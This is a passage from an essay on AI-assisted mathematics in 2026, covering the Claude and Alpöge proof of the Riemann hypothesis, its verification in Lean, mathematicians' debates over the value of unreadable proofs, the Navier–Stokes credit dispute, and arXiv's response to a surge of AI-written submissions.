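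Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length a note in which Alpöge traces the argument back to Stepanov's proof of an easier analogue, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of certain points by constructing a function that vanishes several times at each of them. A nonzero polynomial of degree 100, for example, can have a fivefold zero at no more than 20 points. But recognizing a fivefold zero requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Ideas from a simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √*X* links for a sum over prime powers up to *X*.

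Alpöge had steered the work to the right setting, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This episode is hard to reconcile with Granville's view in 2023 that simulating human creativity on a machine was "very far away".

### What the check established

Eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote. Does the formal statement match the one people have in mind? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

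Only people can settle whether the statement is right. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that quantifies over all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Other mismatches are less obvious. OpenAI's October release had 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never said it did. Checking the code also does not verify the written proof that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof.

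The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favorable case, since mathlib already contained the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before. Their project also formalized Dirichlet's theorem, which covers the primes ending in 7 that had defeated Buzzard's language models. The definition is short:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
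  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The statement starts with an arbitrary complex number *s* and assumes that the zeta function is zero there. It then requires that *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, which excludes exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on, since *n* can be 0. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, even at 1, where the usual zeta function is undefined. Mathlib's value at 1 is about −0.98, not zero, so the condition changes nothing, but it saves readers from having to check. The last line says that the real part of *s* is 1/2. This means one half because real parts are real numbers, whereas 1/2 equals 0 among Lean's natural numbers.

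The name `riemannZeta` could still, in principle, stand for some other function. But Mathlib contains proofs that the function it names equals the familiar sum when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Together, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions the day after the release. Experts had long since vetted the statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code. To make sure that nothing in 17 million lines had changed what the theorem meant, volunteers put mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy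 that could not run any code hidden in the original files.

This is close to the refereeing by independent programs that Granville had asked for. The precaution was reasonable, and even two programs might not have been enough. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. The refutation exploited a bug in Lean's checker, and a separately written checker, Nanoda, missed the error too. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

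Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contained no hidden unproved assumptions. No serious doubt remains that the hypothesis is true.

### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

Granville had also asked for proofs that people can read. Silvia De Toffoli, a contributor to the July issue, and Eamon Duede put the word "proof" in quotation marks in the title of *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* because they think a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. Such a proof gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle go through it themselves. De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs have gaps and mistakes, and that many people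 regard the formal proof as the ideal. But they suggest that the flood of machine formalizations may lead mathematicians to choose another ideal.

One reply is that much of mathematics needs only the truth of the hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that hundreds of published results begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results no longer depend on an assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. Some mathematicians also put reliability first. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, written six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization.

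Anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check, so readers need not take Alpöge's word for the theorem. They do have to trust software instead of following an argument, and De Toffoli and Duede are right that this is a real difference. But "empty" seems too strong, because their complaint is about what people can learn from the proof, and that could change as others work on it.

Some of that work has started. Alpöge expected the argument to become much simpler, "likely immediately". On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original's length, and six checkers accepted it. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Reorganizing a proof in this way was one of Avigad's eighteen uses.

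A proof in ordinary mathematical prose is further off. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

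## Akshay Venkatesh and Michael Harris on what mathematicians value

The argument over the unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis is partly about what mathematicians want from a proof. Akshay Venkatesh wrote about this in 2021, in the first version of *Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research*, when no machine was close to proving such a theorem. Michael Harris agreed that values were the right subject, but he wanted colleagues to examine the technology industry's values as well as their own.

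### ℵ(0) and the next ten years

Woit (2022) quotes the passage that introduces the machine, ℵ(0), in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* ℵ(0) teaches itself high school and college mathematics, then works through every exercise in Springer's *Graduate Texts in Mathematics*, a series of textbooks for doctoral students. The next morning it is released, and mathematicians download its "children" and run them on their own computers. Venkatesh asks what happens over the following decade.

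He set aside whether such a machine could reach mathematics that nobody would ever understand. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that he compared this to a tree falling in an unpopulated forest, since he was only concerned with the effect on people. He was most interested in how the machine would affect the way mathematicians agree about which results matter.

As DeDeo describes it, Venkatesh's account relies on centrality, meaning that a conjecture becomes valuable when it is "linked with many other questions of (prior) importance". Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that the equation by itself has no consequences. But work on it led people to notice that prime factorization can fail to be unique in larger number systems, and then to study those systems for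 their own sake, according to the transcript in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026).

Nobody calculates centrality, and DeDeo's explanation of how people judge it shows why automation might cause trouble. A scientist can find out how much a factor matters by changing it and watching what happens, but a mathematician can't do this with a theorem, because there is no consistent world with finitely many primes in which to see what else goes wrong. Mathematicians rely instead on their experience of being stuck. Someone who fails for months to prove Theorem B, then succeeds with the help of Theorem A, knows how much A matters and can tell colleagues.

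If a machine proves B, nobody has had that experience. People could still count how often the formal proof uses A, but the count would mix deep theorems with trivial ones. DeDeo imagines a "zombie mathematics" in which people celebrate a theorem for its high centrality score. He thinks this is unlikely, because curious mathematicians would get stuck on something else.

DeDeo wrote that people get stuck and machines just grind away. That premise now looks less secure, because Claude went through 650 failed ideas before it improved the bound on the zeros of the zeta function. A log of those failures would be some evidence of where the difficulty lay for Claude, though the same steps may or may not be hard for people.

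### Gowers's reply

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, thought mathematical value was less fragile than this. In a talk abstract on the Collège de France website, he argued that computers able to prove interesting theorems will have to make their own value judgments, and that these judgments, like people's, will reflect objective properties of the vast network of mathematical statements.

The first claim is easy to accept, because a system that can't identify which steps are worth trying won't get far among the infinitely many that Buzzard described. The second claim is harder to test. In a comment on Woit's post, Peter Shor, the computer scientist known for his quantum factoring algorithm, suggested that one sign of good taste is that a theorem from one field turns out to be exactly the tool another field needs. He wondered whether this would continue if computers chose the directions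 of research.

There has been at least one case since. Kontorovich says that a week after OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, people used the ideas in it to settle the sum-product problem. That problem asks whether every finite set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. But people had chosen the unit distance problem for the machine, so this is better evidence about its methods than about its ability to choose good questions.

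In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, Venkatesh (2025) gives a reason to doubt that value is wholly objective. His example is an olympiad problem that AlphaProof solved. The problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stops changing once *n* is large. The only such pair is *a* = *b* = 1.

Venkatesh's training led him to pick a prime *p* and look only at remainders after division by *p*. He found a contradiction whenever an odd *p* divides *ab* + 1, which meant that *ab* + 1 had to be a power of 2, and he dealt with that case separately. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by *ab* + 1, and with that choice the proof is short:

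- There are infinitely many *n* for which *a*ⁿ⁺¹ and *b*ⁿ⁺¹ both leave remainder 1, because *a* and *b* share no factor with *ab* + 1.
- For such an *n*, *a*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as −*b*, since *a* × (−*b*) = 1 − (*ab* + 1). So *ab* + 1 divides *a*ⁿ + *b*, and by symmetry it divides *b*ⁿ + *a*.
- If the greatest common divisor eventually stops changing, *ab* + 1 must divide it for every large *n*. Replacing *n* by *n* + 1 then shows that *ab* + 1 divides both 1 + *b* and 1 + *a*, which is possible only if *a* and *b* are both 1.

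Number theorists like primes partly because division and logarithms still work in arithmetic with remainders modulo a prime, so they can reuse what they learned at school. Venkatesh argues that this arithmetic stands out in mathematics because it suits human psychology. AlphaProof has different limits on time and memory from people, and no particular reason to prefer primes. If the concepts that organize the subject depend on who uses them, so does what looks central. But AlphaProof still used remainders, and Venkatesh says a trained number theorist can move between its approach and the human one without much trouble.

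An older example is more extreme. A group is a basic algebraic structure that textbooks define with a few simple rules. The mathematician William McCune used a theorem prover called OTTER to show that one equation is enough:

```
x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u
```

Venkatesh says he could never use this definition in a course. It is correct and has fewer axioms than the usual one, but it is almost useless for thinking about groups.

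Peter Sarnak of Princeton has proposed an experiment that bears on the disagreement. According to Gamburd, he would give a prover no outside data or theory, state a deep conjecture of Ramanujan's that people have already proved, and ask whether it is true. Sarnak expects the machine to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that people built over decades. If it succeeded by rediscovering those theories, that would strongly support Gowers. ℵ(0) could not take this test because it has learned from the textbooks, and neither could the systems of 2026. Their taste may agree with people's only because they learned it from people.

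### Harris on the industry's reasons

In *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, Harris welcomed Venkatesh's focus on value, saying it lets people see mathematics as "a complex way of life" rather than as the production of theorems for a hypothetical market. He later criticized colleagues in *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values* (2024) for ignoring the wider debate about technology.

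In June 2026, Harris returned to the industry's aims in a Boston Review essay, *Knowledge Collapse*. He says mathematicians want understanding, which they have to share freely for it to count as mathematics. The companies want a machine that reasons, and they see mathematics, as the purest form of reasoning, as a step toward artificial general intelligence. Human understanding of the results has no commercial value to them. They also want prestige. Computers had already confirmed the Riemann hypothesis well enough for any commercial purpose, so in Harris's view a company would seek a proof mainly for the attention and investment it would bring.

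Harris's most concrete example is an email his department received in January from a firm called Handshake AI, which offered mathematicians $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarize research papers. The results would belong to whichever company commissioned the work, and the mathematicians would presumably never learn its name. Harris calls this a textbook case of alienated labor, the opposite of research that people do because they like it.

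The companies' own statements support part of this. OpenAI says it took on the Millennium problems to evaluate a new model, and that it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. Kontorovich, who is much keener on the tools than Harris, said in July that AI companies value theorems because they are "great at marketing", but he expected the companies to leave mathematicians with "a fantastic tool".

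Harris has a stronger case when he says that publicity distorts judgments of importance. He thought the unit distance result was arguably less interesting than a theorem in algebraic geometry that Google DeepMind's Aletheia had proved in March, but the press treated it as historic because of Erdős's name. If so, fame determined how important the result seemed, a role Venkatesh assigned to centrality. The sum-product result suggests that Harris may have underrated the unit distance result.

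Mathematicians have become harder to accuse of indifference. Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame helped write the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It affirms that mathematicians can choose whether and how to use AI, and asks them not to help develop technology for warfare or mass surveillance. Ochigame told Scientific American that no other writing process had "involved so much debate for such a short text". In Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris said the authors wanted to affirm that mathematics flourishes independently of the commercial AI market.

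### Credit for Navier–Stokes

Labor and credit, the subject of Ochigame's *Bulletin* essay, became urgent three months after the Leiden Declaration, with the Navier–Stokes result.

At least three groups contributed to this line of work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing singular solutions by hand for simpler fluid equations. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University built on this for about a year, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) dates their key results for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, to 15 August and a Lean check to 22 August. Alpöge and Buckmaster then tried to turn the machine's difficult arguments into readable papers.

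On 1 September OpenAI heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set its own agents to work. Buckmaster contacted the company on 3 September, and the agents finished on 5 September. Both sides went public on 8 September.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Scientific American reports that OpenAI has denied all allegations. The company recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Outsiders have no way to check this. The proofs differ, and OpenAI's Euler result covers the case without a force.

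According to Gamburd, mathematicians who published a proof used to announce the result, identify who had contributed, and show that the contributors understood it, all at once. Nobody needed to separate these functions, because a person had to understand a deep theorem to prove it. OpenAI's release announced a result, but by Gamburd's account nobody had said publicly that they had read the whole 166-page proof, and it was unclear how much credit belonged to earlier work.

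Gamburd also warns that mathematicians may start to guard their ideas, as they did in the sixteenth century, when Tartaglia revealed his solution of the cubic equation only under an oath of secrecy. On 11 September, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics.

Alpöge and Buckmaster had a checked proof in August but held it back to make it readable. This was risky, since priority usually goes to whoever announces first. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao calls on mathematicians to reward digesting a proof over being first to produce one. This would suit a period in which machines can produce proofs faster than people can read them. It would also be harder to administer, because colleagues would have to judge how well someone explained a proof instead of checking a date.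 Hiring committees under pressure may prefer to go by the date.

### Cheng's hopes and the flood of papers

Cheng wants to weaken this competition for priority and prestige, and hopes technology will help. She describes tools that already make mathematics more cooperative. Recorded lectures led her to spend class time on discussion. Search engines help people who can't memorize the literature, and shared online whiteboards let her do research with people in other cities. She would also like papers in which readers can expand or hide the explanations.

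Her essay is hopeful, but she also reports a failure. When she let audiences submit questions online after talks, confident people asked even more obnoxious questions and shy people still kept quiet, so she went back to walking around the room and talking to people. In her later online book club, anonymous questions worked only because a moderator removed the abusive ones. The technology helped where people had already decided how they wanted to treat each other, and the Navier–Stokes affair can fairly be read the same way.

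Cheng's proposal for publishing has been less successful. Mathematicians already read each other's work on arXiv, the free online server where they post papers before publication. She argued that journals now serve mainly to award prestige and that pure mathematics isn't "prolific enough" to need extreme filters on what people can read.

Cheng praised arXiv for letting people past the gatekeepers, but on 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose in October, to a then-record 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (*Times Higher Education*, November 2026).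 These figures cover all of arXiv's subjects, so they don't show how much of the growth came from pure mathematics.

Referees worry about the same problem. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said on the July panel that strangers send him AI-written proofs and that he won't check them. Cheng's wish for more exposition is more likely to be fulfilled. Venkatesh replied "I think yes, for sure" when an audience member asked whether AI would make mathematicians value teaching and explanation more.

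Cheng could not imagine machines doing creative research "very soon", because people can't tell a machine how to do something they don't understand themselves. She accepted that machines might learn another way, as airplanes fly without flapping their wings, and this is closer to what happened. If machines ever did her research and teaching better than she could, she planned to retire and become a pianist.

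### Who owns the machine

Like the systems of 2026, ℵ(0) learned from what people had written, and many copies of it work at once. The clearest difference is that mathematicians in the thought experiment run the copies themselves.

OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model, and few mathematics departments could pay for such a search even if OpenAI let them. An audience member at the congress had raised this worry in July, noting that mathematicians used to need only pen and paper. Kontorovich answered that several groups, including his own, were building open-source models, which were behind but catching up. Mathematicians can also do a lot with commercially available models, as Alpöge and Buckmaster showed.

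Ownership matters for Venkatesh's argument because whoever runs the machine chooses which problems it works on. When OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Euler problem, the company moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. Mathematicians would have had no say in this. But the companies have mostly gone after problems that mathematicians had already singled out, such as the Millennium problems and Erdős's questions, so mathematicians' earlier judgments of what is important still have much of their influence.

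ℵ(0) also arrives overnight, whereas mathematicians had more than two years between AlphaProof's silver medal and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Venkatesh revised the question during that time, and on the July panel he said that it probably makes little sense to ask whether machines can do what mathematicians value now, because using machines will quickly change what they value. He also doubted that proof was the central activity of research, which felt to him more like storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. He hoped that AI would lead mathematicians to put more value on human understanding and to treat their subject as one of the humanities as well as a science. He said they had stressed the scientific side since the Second World War because that was where the money was.

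The host Steven Strogatz asked whether mathematics would still be fun if machines did all of it better. Venkatesh recalled that when he arrived at graduate school, he met people who were much better at mathematics than he was, but he was still happy to spend his life on it.

That answers the question about fun well, but those classmates did not put his place in the program at risk. Vakil said on the same panel that people were already using AI as a pretext to cut jobs and graduate student funding. Harris puts this year's loss in the United States at 200 mathematics PhDs.
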